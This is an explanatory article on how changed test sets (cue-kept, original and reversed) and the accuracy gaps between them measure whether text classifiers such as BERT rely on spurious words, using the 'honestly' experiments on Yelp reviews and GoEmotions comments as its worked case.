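# Measuring whether a language model relies on spurious words: original, anti-shortcut and delta results in sentiment and emotion classification

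## What a lexical shortcut is and how changed test sets reveal it

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a restaurant review. Most current classifiers are language models that learn rules from examples labelled by people, and some of those rules are unintended. A classifier may reach high accuracy by relying on a word that just happened to appear with a label in its training data. Researchers test for this by changing where the word occurs in the test data and comparing the scores.

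A person would call the review "Honestly, the noodles were superb" positive because of the word "superb". But if "honestly" occurred mostly in favourable reviews in the training data, a much cruder rule that labels any text containing "honestly" as positive would also get this review right. The same rule would get "Honestly, the noodles were cold" wrong, no matter how negative the rest of the review was.

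In this example, "honestly" is a *cue*, meaning a word, name or other surface feature whose link with the label is being tested. The crude rule is a *lexical shortcut*, a decision rule that predicts the label from a word that is irrelevant to the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts more broadly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions.

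The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" for a link in the data between the label and a feature irrelevant to the task, and "shortcut" only where a model bases its decisions on such a link. Counting words in a training set can therefore reveal a possible shortcut, but it can't show that a model uses it. Relevance also depends on the task. A director's name is irrelevant to whether a reviewer liked the film, but it is the answer if the task is to name the director. For some words, people disagree about whether they are relevant.

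### Why an ordinary test set misses it

Researchers usually shuffle their labelled texts, train on most of them and hold back the rest as a test set. This catches a model that has only memorised its training texts, but it cannot catch a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same coincidental links between words and labels in both parts. If four in five of the reviews containing "honestly" are favourable overall, then roughly four in five will be favourable in the held-out part too, and the rule that "honestly" means a favourable review will work as well there as it did in training. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this condition as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the text and Y the label, and a changed test set deliberately breaks it.

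To illustrate the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these images: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but that result could not show which rule it used. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

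A name can also be a shortcut in film reviews. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, point out that "Spielberg" is correlated with positive reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films were well reviewed. A classifier that treats the name as praise loses no accuracy on a random test set, but it starts to misclassify reviews when he makes a bad film.

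A high score also doesn't prove that the model needs the cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where words such as "not" often give the answer away. They collected 148 new items written to avoid the best-known cues, and all eight large language models they tested still got 93 to 98% right, so those models could do the task properly. A benchmark can show whether a model used the cue or the proper inference only if it includes items where the two lead to different answers.

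### Why sentiment and emotion labels invite shortcuts

In sentiment classification, a model labels a writer's judgement as favourable or unfavourable, or rates it on a scale such as one to five stars. In emotion classification, it identifies which feeling the writer expresses. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a common source of data for emotion classification. It contains 58,000 English comments from Reddit, which human raters marked with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral.

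In both tasks, single words provide much of the information needed to choose the label. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers built on BERT and two related language models on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. They randomly shuffled the words in sentences that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and the classifiers still labelled about 84% of them correctly. On a grammar task, shuffling reduced accuracy to about 51%, where guessing gives 50%. They also found that the polarity of one salient word predicts the label of an SST-2 sentence at least 60% of the time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that newer models also keep most of their SST-2 performance when words are removed or shuffled.

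A classifier that labels a scrambled sentence positive because it contains "thrilling" is relying on a good word. But training on labels alone gives a model little to tell good words from bad ones. Demszky and colleagues scored words by how much more often they occur with one emotion than with the others, and counted any score above 3 as highly significant. "Thanks" scores 75 for gratitude, but "for" scores 24 and "you" scores 18, though neither expresses gratitude. For excitement, "excited" scores 21 and "cake" scores 8, the same as "wow". This is probably because Reddit users congratulate each other on their "cake day", the anniversary of joining. The link between "cake" and excitement is real in this data, but a model that learns it has learned nothing useful about emotion.

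Wang and Culotta found the same thing in a simple classifier that they fitted, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. The words with large positive weights included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". The name of the action-film actor Steven Seagal had a larger negative weight than "failure", so the size of a weight evidently cannot separate words that express sentiment from spurious ones.

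They distinguish genuine evidence from shortcuts by imagining a word replaced. A word is genuine evidence if, all else being equal, one would expect it to help determine the label. Replacing "refreshing" with "rare" in a sentence about a film may well change the label, but replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" should not. Changed test sets apply much the same test to a trained model.

### The four kinds of test set

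Suppose again that "honestly" was associated with favourable reviews in the training data. The table shows how one favourable and one unfavourable review would appear in each kind of test set.

| Test set | Favourable review | Unfavourable review |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The noodles were superb. | The noodles were cold. |
| Cue-kept | Honestly, the noodles were superb. | The noodles were cold. |
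| Reversed | The noodles were superb. | Honestly, the noodles were cold. |
| Cue-removed | The noodles were superb. | The noodles were cold. |

The *original* test set contains the texts before the researchers inserted or changed a cue. In the *cue-kept* test set, the cue appears with the same labels as in training, so the shortcut works. In the *reversed* test set, which many papers call the anti-shortcut or anti-test set, the cue points to the wrong label. The *cue-removed* test set contains texts from which the researchers removed a cue by deleting or rephrasing it.

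The original and cue-removed rows are identical here only because the researchers added "honestly" themselves. When the reviewer wrote the cue, the two rows differ. For example, "Spielberg directs with a light hand" is an original text, and "The director has a light hand" is its cue-removed version. Such an original test set already contains the link between name and label at its natural strength, so it is not a neutral baseline.

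The favourable review in the reversed set has the same text as in the original set, but it can still mislead a model that has learned to treat the absence of "honestly" as a sign of an unfavourable review. Real test sets are less regular than the table, since researchers often insert the cue with a certain probability for each label. *Cue strength* is how closely the cue is associated with the label in the training data.

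Some researchers sort texts instead of editing them. Wang and Culotta divided their test sentences by whether a spurious word would help or mislead the classifier, so a positive sentence with "Spielberg" falls in one group and a negative sentence with "Spielberg" in the other. The sentences are unaltered, but each group contains different ones, so one group may be harder. Edited test sets use the same reviews in every version.

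### Scores, gaps and runs

Papers in this field report a *gap*, often called delta (Δ), which is the score on one test set minus the score on another. If a classifier gets 90% right on the cue-kept set and 60% on the reversed set, the gap is 30 points. Delta means little unless the reader knows which two sets were compared.

The score is usually accuracy or macro F1. *Accuracy* is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly. It can make a classifier look better than it is when some labels are much more common than others. Of the 36,308 GoEmotions training comments with exactly one label, 12,823 are neutral and 39 express grief (*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, 2026). A program that always answered "neutral" would be 35% accurate on these comments without recognising any emotion.

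*Macro F1* avoids this problem. Each label's F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For grief, precision is the share of texts the classifier called "grief" that were grief, and recall is the share of grief texts it found. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all labels, so grief counts as much as neutral. The program that always answers "neutral" gets a macro F1 of about 0.02. The BERT classifier of Demszky and colleagues averaged 0.46 on the full set of labels, with 0.86 for gratitude and zero for grief. Grief lacks telling words like "thanks" for gratitude, but it is also among the rarest labels, so the lack of such words only partly explains the difference.

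A language model can acquire a shortcut during *fine-tuning* or *in-context learning*. For fine-tuning, researchers take a model already trained on large amounts of general text and train it further on labelled examples, which changes its internal parameters. For in-context learning, they leave the parameters unchanged and put a few labelled examples in the prompt, before the text to be labelled.

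Fine-tuning involves chance, for instance in the order of the training texts. A *random seed* is a number that fixes these chance choices, and a *run* is one training of a model from one seed. Two runs on the same data can end with different accuracies and different gaps. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted "honestly" into restaurant reviews and Reddit comments. Because runs can differ, they trained BERT five times in each setting and report the average gap and its variance across runs.

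Published tables use "test" and "original" for different things. In the tables of Zhou and colleagues, "Test" is the cue-kept set, "Ori-Test" the original set and "Anti-Test" the reversed set. The cue may have raised the "Test" score, so it is not an ordinary held-out score. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, studied cues in prompts, and their "Ori" column gives the result for unaltered test texts with unaltered prompts. The model in that column was not exposed to the planted cue, whereas the model scored under "Ori-Test" was trained on the cue and only the test texts are unaltered.

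### From pictures and pronouns to reviews

Reversed test sets came to text classification from two neighbouring tasks, through papers that appeared in print in 2018. One task was visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a picture. Models often gave the most common answer, such as "white" to any question beginning "what color is", making little use of the picture. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) argued that random splits hid this problem. They re-split an existing dataset so that the most common answers differed between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "what sport" was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. One widely used model had an accuracy of 55.86% on the old split and 26.88% on the new one. They retrained the model for the new split, so the figures come from two separately trained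 versions, not one version tested on both splits.

The other task was coreference resolution, working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) gives an example: "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." Here "he" fits the stereotype of a male physician. With "she", the right answer is still the physician, but the stereotype points to the secretary. Three systems scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher on the stereotypical sentences than on the anti-stereotypical ones. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) also uses this kind of difference, measured in accuracy and written as ΔS.

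Zhao and colleagues noted that a gap in scores shows that a system is biased, but the lack of one may not show that it is free of bias. For example, one neural system did badly on WinoBias, their set of purpose-built sentences, but when they swapped the genders in ordinary documents, its score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. The ordinary documents contained enough other evidence that the system did not need the stereotype.

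Similar tests soon followed for text classifiers. Du and colleagues describe HANS, a test set that exposes natural language inference models that rely on word overlap between two sentences, and a symmetric test set for checking factual claims. Tang and colleagues applied the idea to sentiment, citing both 2018 papers as the pattern for their anti-shortcut test set. They took a neutral word or sentence that had appeared with one label in the prompt and inserted it into test reviews with the opposite label. Zhou and colleagues then built versions of reviews and emotion-labelled comments that kept or reversed the link between cue and label, and varied the strength of the cue in training.

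## What each difference between test sets measures

The gap between results on two test sets depends on how strongly the cue affects the model's predictions and how often the researchers inserted it. A short formula separates these two factors and shows why different pairs of test sets give different gaps for the same model.

### The formula for the gap

Suppose researchers make a cue-kept set and a reversed set from the same original test texts. A *class* is all the texts that have the same correct label, such as all the favourable reviews. For each class, let

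- w be its share of all the test texts,
- p be the fraction of its texts that contain the cue in the cue-kept set,
- q be the fraction that contain the cue in the reversed set,
- a(1) be the model's accuracy on its texts with the cue, and
- a(0) be the model's accuracy on its texts without the cue.

In the cue-kept set, the model gets a(1) right on the fraction p of the class that has the cue and a(0) right on the rest. Its accuracy on the class is therefore p·a(1) + (1 − p)·a(0), which is the same as a(0) + p(a(1) − a(0)). In the reversed set it is a(0) + q(a(1) − a(0)). Subtracting one from the other removes the lone a(0) and leaves (p − q)(a(1) − a(0)). Weighting each class by its share and adding up over the classes, which is what the sign Σ means, gives the whole gap:

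Δ (cue-kept minus reversed) = Σ w (p − q) (a(1) − a(0))

The researchers choose w, p and q when they build the test sets. Only a(1) − a(0), the *effect* of the cue in that class, depends on the model. If the cue is equally common in both versions of a class, p − q is zero and the class adds nothing to the gap, however large the effect is.

The formula holds for accuracy but not for macro F1, because a class's precision also depends on how many texts from other classes the model wrongly assigns to it.

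The derivation assumes that both sets contain the same texts, because otherwise the two a(0) terms may differ and not cancel. The sets contain different texts when researchers sort texts instead of editing them. For example, *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compares reviews that mention a concept such as food with reviews that don't. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) points out that when a model predicts a label more often for texts with a natural cue, something else in those texts could be responsible. It therefore edits the cue out of each text and compares the model's output before and after.

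The derivation also assumes that, within a class, whether a text gets the cue does not depend on its content. If researchers put "honestly" only into the longest favourable reviews, a(1) would describe long reviews and a(0) shorter ones. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, describe a similar problem between classes. When researchers alter the texts of only one class, the effect of the alteration is mixed with the effects of everything else that distinguishes that class. They avoided this by first giving the texts random labels, whereas the gap formula avoids it by comparing texts only within the same class.

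Even with random insertion, the formula is exact only on average, because the texts that get the cue may be slightly easier or harder than the rest. This matters most in small test sets such as Zhou and colleagues' 680 GoEmotions comments, where one percentage point of accuracy is about seven comments. Researchers can avoid this noise by scoring every text both with and without the cue. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) does something similar, scoring each film review in three versions that differ only in the actor's name.

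### One model, three gaps

Suppose that half the test reviews are positive and half are negative, and that the cue marked positive reviews in training. In the cue-kept set, the cue appears in every positive review and no negative ones. In the reversed set, it appears in every negative review and no positive ones. The model's accuracies are as follows.

| | With the cue | Without the cue | Effect of the cue |
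|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 0.95 | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Negative reviews | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.35 |

On the cue-kept set the model scores (0.95 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.925. On the original set, which has no cue at all, it scores (0.80 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.85, and on the reversed set (0.80 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.675. These scores give three different gaps:

- cue-kept minus reversed is 0.25
- cue-kept minus original is 0.075
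- original minus reversed is 0.175

The formula gives the same result for the largest gap, cue-kept minus reversed: 0.5 × 1 × 0.15 + 0.5 × (−1) × (−0.35) = 0.075 + 0.175 = 0.25. The two smaller gaps add up to this one. Cue-kept minus original measures how much the cue helps when it points to the right label. Here that gap comes entirely from the positive reviews, because the negative ones are identical in both sets. Original minus reversed measures how much the cue harms when it points to the wrong label, and here it comes entirely from the negative reviews. For other designs, the helpful part is Σ w p (a(1) − a(0)) and the harmful part is −Σ w q (a(1) − a(0)).

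So one paper could report a gap of 7.5 points and another a gap of 25 points for the same model. Real results differ by as much. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, planted actors' names in film reviews and used ordinary training to fit a classifier to them. It scored 0.870 when the name agreed with the label, 0.759 on the unedited reviews and 0.574 when the name disagreed. The gap is 0.296 between the first and third scores, 0.111 between the first and second, and 0.185 between the second and third.

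The shortcut may also lower such a model's original score. In the example, the model does worse on positive reviews without the cue than on negative ones, perhaps because it learned to treat a missing cue as a sign of a negative review. If so, original minus reversed understates the harm, because the shortcut has already lowered the original score.

### The largest possible gap

Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so the effect of the cue in any class lies between −1 and 1, and each class can add at most w|p − q| to the gap. The largest possible gap for a design is therefore Σ w|p − q|, which in the example is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A model that answered "positive" whenever the cue was present and "negative" whenever it was absent would reach this maximum, because it would be right on every cue-kept review and wrong on every reversed one.

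Now suppose the researchers insert the cue less consistently, in 75% of positive and 25% of negative reviews for the cue-kept set, and swap those percentages for the reversed set. The model and its four accuracies are the same, but p − q is now 0.5 for positive reviews and −0.5 for negative ones, so the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A reader comparing the two gaps would think the model relied on the cue half as much in the second case.

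Dividing each gap by its ceiling solves this. The first design gives 0.25 / 1 and the second gives 0.125 / 0.5, so both gaps are 25% of the largest possible. Published gaps also need to be divided by their ceilings before they are compared across datasets. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the ceiling is 0.6 for Yelp reviews, but for GoEmotions comments it depends on how common each emotion is in the test set.

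The resulting percentage is a weighted average of the cue's effects in each class, with the most weight on the classes where the cue's frequency changes most. An effect counts as positive when it goes in the direction of the shortcut. Two designs that weight the classes differently can still give different percentages for the same model.

A model that classifies the original texts well also cannot reach the ceiling. The model in the example already gets 80% of positive reviews right without the cue, so the cue can raise its accuracy on them by at most 0.20. The cue can lower its accuracy on negative reviews by at most 0.90. The gap therefore cannot exceed (0.20 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.55, and the model's gap of 0.25 is nearly half of that. So a gap of 25% of the ceiling does not mean that the model uses the cue for a quarter of its decisions.

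With more than two classes, even a model that uses only the cue may not reach the ceiling. A single word is either present or absent, so a rule based on it alone can predict only two classes. It gets texts from every other class wrong, whether or not they contain the cue.

### Damage that any inserted word would do

An inserted word can also lower accuracy without acting as a shortcut, for example by interrupting a phrase or making a short comment read strangely. Suppose a model has learned no link between the cue and the label, but inserting the cue lowers its accuracy by 0.10 in both classes, from 0.80 to 0.70 on positive reviews and from 0.90 to 0.80 on negative ones. In the two-class design above, the model scores 0.80 on the cue-kept set, 0.85 on the original set and 0.80 on the reversed set.

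Cue-kept minus reversed is zero, as it should be for a model with no shortcut. Both sets have the cue in half of their texts, so both scores drop by the same amount and the difference is unaffected. But original minus reversed is 0.05, because only the reversed set has inserted words. Using this gap to measure reliance would overstate it by five points.

The loss cancels only if it is the same in every class and the cue is equally common overall in both sets. If 80% of the test reviews were positive, the cue would appear in 80% of the cue-kept set but only 20% of the reversed set. The same loss of 0.10 would then produce a gap of −0.06, which could hide a real shortcut effect of about that size.

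Research on images shows how large this kind of damage can be. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, tested whether image classifiers rely on backgrounds by cutting out the main object and pasting it onto another picture's background. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got 96.2% of the original pictures right. Its accuracy fell by 19.9 points, to 76.3%, when the new background came from a randomly chosen class. It lost 13.9 of those points, falling to 82.3%, even when the new background came from the same class as the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy on one edited set from the accuracy on the other, which gives a gap of 6.0 points.

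Text researchers can do the same by inserting something into every text in both sets. In one design by Zhou and colleagues, every review began with a sentence naming either the country or the city where it was written, and which one it named depended on the rating. The formula still applies if a(1) is the accuracy with a country and a(0) the accuracy with a city. If both kinds of sentence reduce accuracy equally within each class, the reduction cancels, even if it is larger for some classes than for others.

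The concept measure of Zhou, Xu and colleagues also cancels a uniform loss. For two classes, it is the effect of the concept in the positive class minus its effect in the negative class. With the numbers from the worked example, it would be 0.15 − (−0.35) = 0.50. This is twice the cue-kept-minus-reversed gap, because the gap averages over two equal classes and their measure does not. Their figures are therefore on a different scale from ordinary gaps. They also compare different texts.

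### Subtracting the gap of a control model

The effects in the worked example, +0.15 and −0.35, have at least two explanations. The inserted word may lower the score by 0.10 in both classes and also push the model towards "positive", which adds 0.25 on positive reviews and subtracts 0.25 on negative ones. Or the word may only push the model towards "positive", changing more answers on negative reviews because the score on positive reviews had little room to rise. This one model's scores can't show which explanation is right.

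Researchers can compare the model under study with a *control model*, which is the same kind of model trained in the same way, except that the cue has no link with the label in its training data. They score both models on the same test sets and subtract the control model's gap from the gap of the model under study. For example, if the control model loses 0.10 in both classes when the cue is inserted, as in the example of pure damage, they subtract 0.10 from the other model's loss in each class.

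| | Cue-kept minus reversed | Cue-kept minus original | Original minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under study | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Control model | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The correction changes the second and third gaps but not the first. Before the correction, the cue appeared to hurt performance more than twice as much as it helped. After it, the two effects are equal, which supports the explanation that combines damage with an equal push in both classes.

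A control model's gap also reflects associations that the model had before this training. If "honestly" already suggested a complaint, inserting it would make the control model label more reviews negative, and its cue-kept-minus-reversed gap would be below zero. Subtracting that negative gap makes the corrected gap larger than the raw one. The corrected gap then measures how much the model learned from the planted link, while the raw gap measures how much the cue changes the finished model's accuracy. The raw gap can be small because an old association and a new shortcut partly cancel.

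Researchers can train the control model on texts without the cue, or on texts in which the cue is equally common in every class. The choice matters because a model may handle a word better once it has seen it in training. Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on texts with typing errors, shuffled words and other alterations absent from their training data, and how much of the loss they recover when altered texts are added to that data. A control model that has never seen the cue may therefore lose more accuracy when the cue appears than the model under study, which has seen it often. For a planted cue, it seems better to train the control model on texts that contain the cue at the same overall rate, but placed at random regardless of class.

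*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple control, a BERT model trained only on the original data. A second BERT model was trained on the same data plus copies of film reviews and online comments with artificial words inserted. Each copy's label depended only on the inserted words. On new texts labelled the same way, the models trained with the copies got at least 99.7% right, while the control models got 50%. Since the rest of the text gave no information about the label, the inserted words must account for the difference. Training with the copies lowered BERT's accuracy on the unedited test texts by at most 0.6 points on average, so an ordinary test would have shown almost no sign that the model relied on these words.

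Tang and colleagues, who planted cues in prompts, used a control that needs no extra training. They gave the models prompts without the cue and tested them on the reviews that contained it. Accuracy changed by less than 4 points, far too little to explain their largest drops, such as 41.45 points for GPT2-large on one set of film reviews. But some of their drops were under one point, and damage from the inserted word is enough to explain those.

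Subtraction has a cost. Both gaps vary between training runs, so the corrected gap is usually less certain than the raw one.

### Accuracy below chance

On a test set with two equally common classes, a model that guesses gets about 50% right. An inserted word that only makes the model's answers more random can lower its accuracy towards 50%, but not much further. Accuracy clearly below 50% means the model is systematically wrong, which on a reversed set suggests that the misleading cue often outweighs the rest of the text.

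Grunenwald and colleagues trained a classifier to label book reviews as helpful or unhelpful, with equal numbers of each. They inserted artificial words that agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training texts and 90% of the other half, but always disagreed with it in the test texts. With ordinary training, the classifier got 11.7% of the test reviews right, so reversing all its answers would have given 88.3% accuracy.

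Accuracy below chance doesn't show where the model learned to follow the word. A word that had always made the model answer "positive" would produce the same result if researchers inserted it only into negative reviews, so the control model is still necessary. The test set must also contain all the classes in equal numbers, because a model that calls everything positive scores 0% on a set of negative reviews even without a cue. A model can also rely on a cue while scoring above chance. The model in the worked example scores 0.675 on the reversed set, although the cue changes many of its answers.

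### Why a gap of zero is weak evidence

Zhou and colleagues write that the gap of a model that is robust to shortcuts should approach zero, but a gap near zero does not show that a model is robust. A program that answers "positive" to everything has a gap of exactly zero without understanding any of the text, because its accuracy in each class is the same with and without the cue. Tang and colleagues found a case close to this with GPT2-base, a small language model. It got 50.21% of SST-2 sentences right and lost only 0.21 points on the reversed set, since its accuracy was already barely above chance.

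A small gap can also come with middling accuracy. A2R, a training method that makes a model choose the sentences it bases its label on, had a gap of only 0.004 in the country-and-city design. But even when the added sentence pointed to the right rating, it got only about half of the Yelp reviews right, compared with 65% for ordinary BERT. This is still better than GPT2-base's result, since guessing among five ratings gives 20%, but the model may have avoided the shortcut partly by giving up other useful evidence.

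A cue's effects can also cancel within a class. If the cue corrects the model's answers on ten positive reviews and introduces errors on ten others, a(1) − a(0) is zero for that class even though twenty answers changed. Counting the changed answers would reveal this. Effects can cancel between classes as well, which is why Grunenwald and colleagues advise caution about a low average gap in their own results.

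Accuracy also changes only when a cue changes the model's final answer. If inserting "honestly" into a negative review raises the model's probability for "positive" from 5% to 45%, the answer is still "negative" and the accuracy gap stays at zero. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore measure the change in probability for each edited text and test whether the average change is larger than chance would produce. This should detect weaker reliance, but when Zhang and colleagues compared probability-based and accuracy-based measures on their altered texts, they found that accuracy distinguished better between cases.

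A competent model that doesn't react to the cue may still use a different shortcut. For example, a classifier that ignores "honestly" may treat "Spielberg" as praise, and test sets that vary only "honestly" would not reveal this.

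## The word "honestly" in Yelp reviews and GoEmotions comments

To test how readily a model picks up an irrelevant word, Zhou and colleagues inserted "honestly" into Yelp reviews and short Reddit comments from GoEmotions. The model had to rate the reviews from one to five stars and label the comments as neutral, amusement, joy or excitement. They scored BERT on the cue-kept, original and reversed versions of each text set, so readers can calculate all three gaps between the scores. The word misled BERT far more often in the comments than in the reviews, although the mix of emotions in the comment set exaggerates the difference.

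### How the researchers planted the word

The Yelp data has equal numbers of reviews for each rating, with 9,500 reviews for training and 10,000 for testing. The GoEmotions data has 1,619 comments for training and 680 for testing, all under four of the dataset's 28 labels, which were chosen to form a scale of rising emotion. The standard GoEmotions test set, as hosted on Hugging Face, has 5,427 comments.

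Zhou and colleagues first deleted "honestly" wherever it already occurred. They then inserted it at the start of a randomly chosen sentence, with a probability that depended on the label.

| Label | Chance of "honestly" in the cue-kept set | Chance in the reversed set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star | 0% | 100% |
| 2 stars | 25% | 75% |
| 3 stars | 50% | 50% |
| 4 stars | 75% | 25% |
| 5 stars | 100% | 0% |
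| Neutral | 0% | 100% |
| Amusement | 33% | 67% |
| Joy | 67% | 33% |
| Excitement | 100% | 0% |

For the training data, they multiplied the cue-kept percentages by a cue strength of 1.0, 0.8 or 0.6. At a strength of 0.6, 60% of the five-star training reviews and 45% of the four-star ones contain "honestly". The test sets always use the full percentages, so the ceiling on the gap stays the same and any change in the gap must come from the training data.

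"Honestly" is an equally reliable sign of a good review at all three cue strengths. At each strength, about 40% of the Yelp training reviews that contain it have five stars, 30% have four, 20% have three and 10% have two. Lowering the strength changes how common the word is and how much one can infer about a review's rating from its absence.

| Cue strength | Training reviews with "honestly" | Five-star share of the reviews without it |
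|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 11% |

If the word had no link with the rating, the last column would be 20%. At full strength, every five-star training review contains "honestly", so BERT can rule out five stars whenever the word is missing without making an error in training. At a strength of 0.8, about 380 of the 1,900 five-star training reviews lack the word, and the same rule gets all of them wrong.

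### BERT's scores

In each run, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with 15 passes through the training texts. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

| Dataset | Cue strength | Cue-kept | Original | Reversed | Cue-kept minus reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1.0 | 0.634 | 0.540 | 0.364 | 0.270 |
| Yelp | 0.8 | 0.628 | 0.591 | 0.542 | 0.085 |
| Yelp | 0.6 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.586 | 0.028 |
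| GoEmotions | 1.0 | 0.914 | 0.888 | 0.203 | 0.712 |
| GoEmotions | 0.8 | 0.802 | 0.851 | 0.493 | 0.308 |
| GoEmotions | 0.6 | 0.865 | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.055 |

(Some gaps differ from the scores shown by 0.001 because of rounding.)

The gap falls as the cue weakens, from 0.270 to 0.028 on Yelp and from 0.712 to 0.055 on GoEmotions. This is the best evidence that BERT learned to rely on "honestly" during this training. Because the test texts stayed about the same, the gap should have too if BERT had already associated the word with praise, or if the word simply made texts harder to read.

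On Yelp, the problem hardly shows in the cue-kept score, which is only 0.020 higher at full strength than at 0.6. Over the same range, the original score falls by 0.070 and the reversed score by 0.222. The original score would fall like this if BERT had learned that a review without "honestly" cannot have five stars, because no review in the original set has the planted word. The 0.094 difference between the cue-kept and original scores therefore arises partly because the word's absence lowers the original score, not only because its presence raises the cue-kept score.

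Between the two Yelp test sets, the share of reviews containing "honestly" changes by 100 percentage points for one-star and five-star reviews, by 50 points for two-star and four-star reviews, and not at all for three-star reviews. Each rating makes up a fifth of the set, so the ceiling for Yelp is 0.6. BERT's gap at full strength is 45% of this ceiling.

Even a program that used only the word "honestly" would not reach a gap of 0.6. Its best rule would be to answer five stars when the word is present and one star when it is absent, which would get 40% of the cue-kept reviews right and none of the reversed ones, a gap of 0.4. BERT gets 36.4% of the reversed reviews right, compared with 20% for guessing, so it must also be using the rest of the review.

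Accuracy also treats all wrong Yelp ratings alike. If "honestly" changes a correct prediction of four stars to five, accuracy falls by as much as if it had changed a correct prediction of one star to five. BERT already gets about two in five original reviews wrong at the weakest cue strength, so many reviews are probably borderline between neighbouring ratings, and a small effect from the word is enough to change the answer. The gap measures the net change in correct answers, but not how far the word moved the ratings.

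### The unequal classes in GoEmotions

In GoEmotions, the share of comments with the word changes by 100 percentage points for neutral and excitement and by 33 points for amusement and joy. If the four emotions were equally common, the same calculation would give a ceiling of (1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 1) / 4 = 0.667. BERT's gap is 0.712, which is above that ceiling, so the emotions can't be equally common.

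If x is the share of test comments that are neutral or excited, the ceiling is x + (1 − x)/3, which reaches 0.712 only if x is at least about 0.57. Zhou and colleagues give the number of reviews for each Yelp rating but not the number of comments for each emotion.

BERT's scores nevertheless imply that neutral comments make up at least about 40% of the test set. Its accuracy at full strength falls by 0.685 from the original set to the reversed set. Excitement comments never receive the word in the reversed set, so they contribute nothing to this fall. Amusement and joy make up at most 43% of the comments, and no more than about two-thirds of those receive the word, so together they can lower accuracy by at most 0.29. Neutral comments must account for the other 0.40 or so, and they can't lower accuracy by more than their share of the set. The figure is approximate because the researchers inserted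 the word at random.

Some imbalance is natural in this data. Demszky and colleagues report that neutral makes up 26% of all labels in GoEmotions, about as much as nine or ten average emotions combined. But the imbalance makes the raw gaps of the two datasets hard to compare. The ceiling for GoEmotions is between 0.712 and 1, so BERT's gap is at least 71% of it, compared with 45% for Yelp. BERT seems to depend on "honestly" 1.6 to 2.2 times as much in the GoEmotions comments as in the Yelp reviews, which is less than the 2.6 times difference between the raw gaps.

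Several differences between the datasets could explain the rest, but the experiment cannot separate them. Demszky and colleagues kept only comments of 3 to 30 words, counting punctuation marks, so one added word is a larger part of a comment than of most reviews. BERT also had about a sixth as many training texts from GoEmotions as from Yelp. The human raters chose "neutral" when they were not certain that a comment expressed any emotion, so a neutral comment may contain little evidence against a misleading cue.

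### What a study without a reversed set would have missed

On GoEmotions at full strength, BERT gets about 466 more comments wrong on the reversed set than on the original set. Its accuracy on the reversed set is 20.3%, which is lower than the 25% it would get by choosing among the four labels at random and about half of what it would get by always answering "neutral". Its cue-kept accuracy is only 0.026 higher than its original accuracy, or about 18 comments, so researchers who compared only those two sets could easily have concluded that BERT hardly used the word.

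The cue-kept set could not have shown this. It leaves the neutral comments unchanged, so the word cannot affect accuracy on them. BERT also classifies 88.8% of the original comments correctly, so a helpful cue could raise accuracy by at most 11.2 points. The reversed set adds "honestly" to every neutral comment, and BERT's training data contained no neutral comments with that word.

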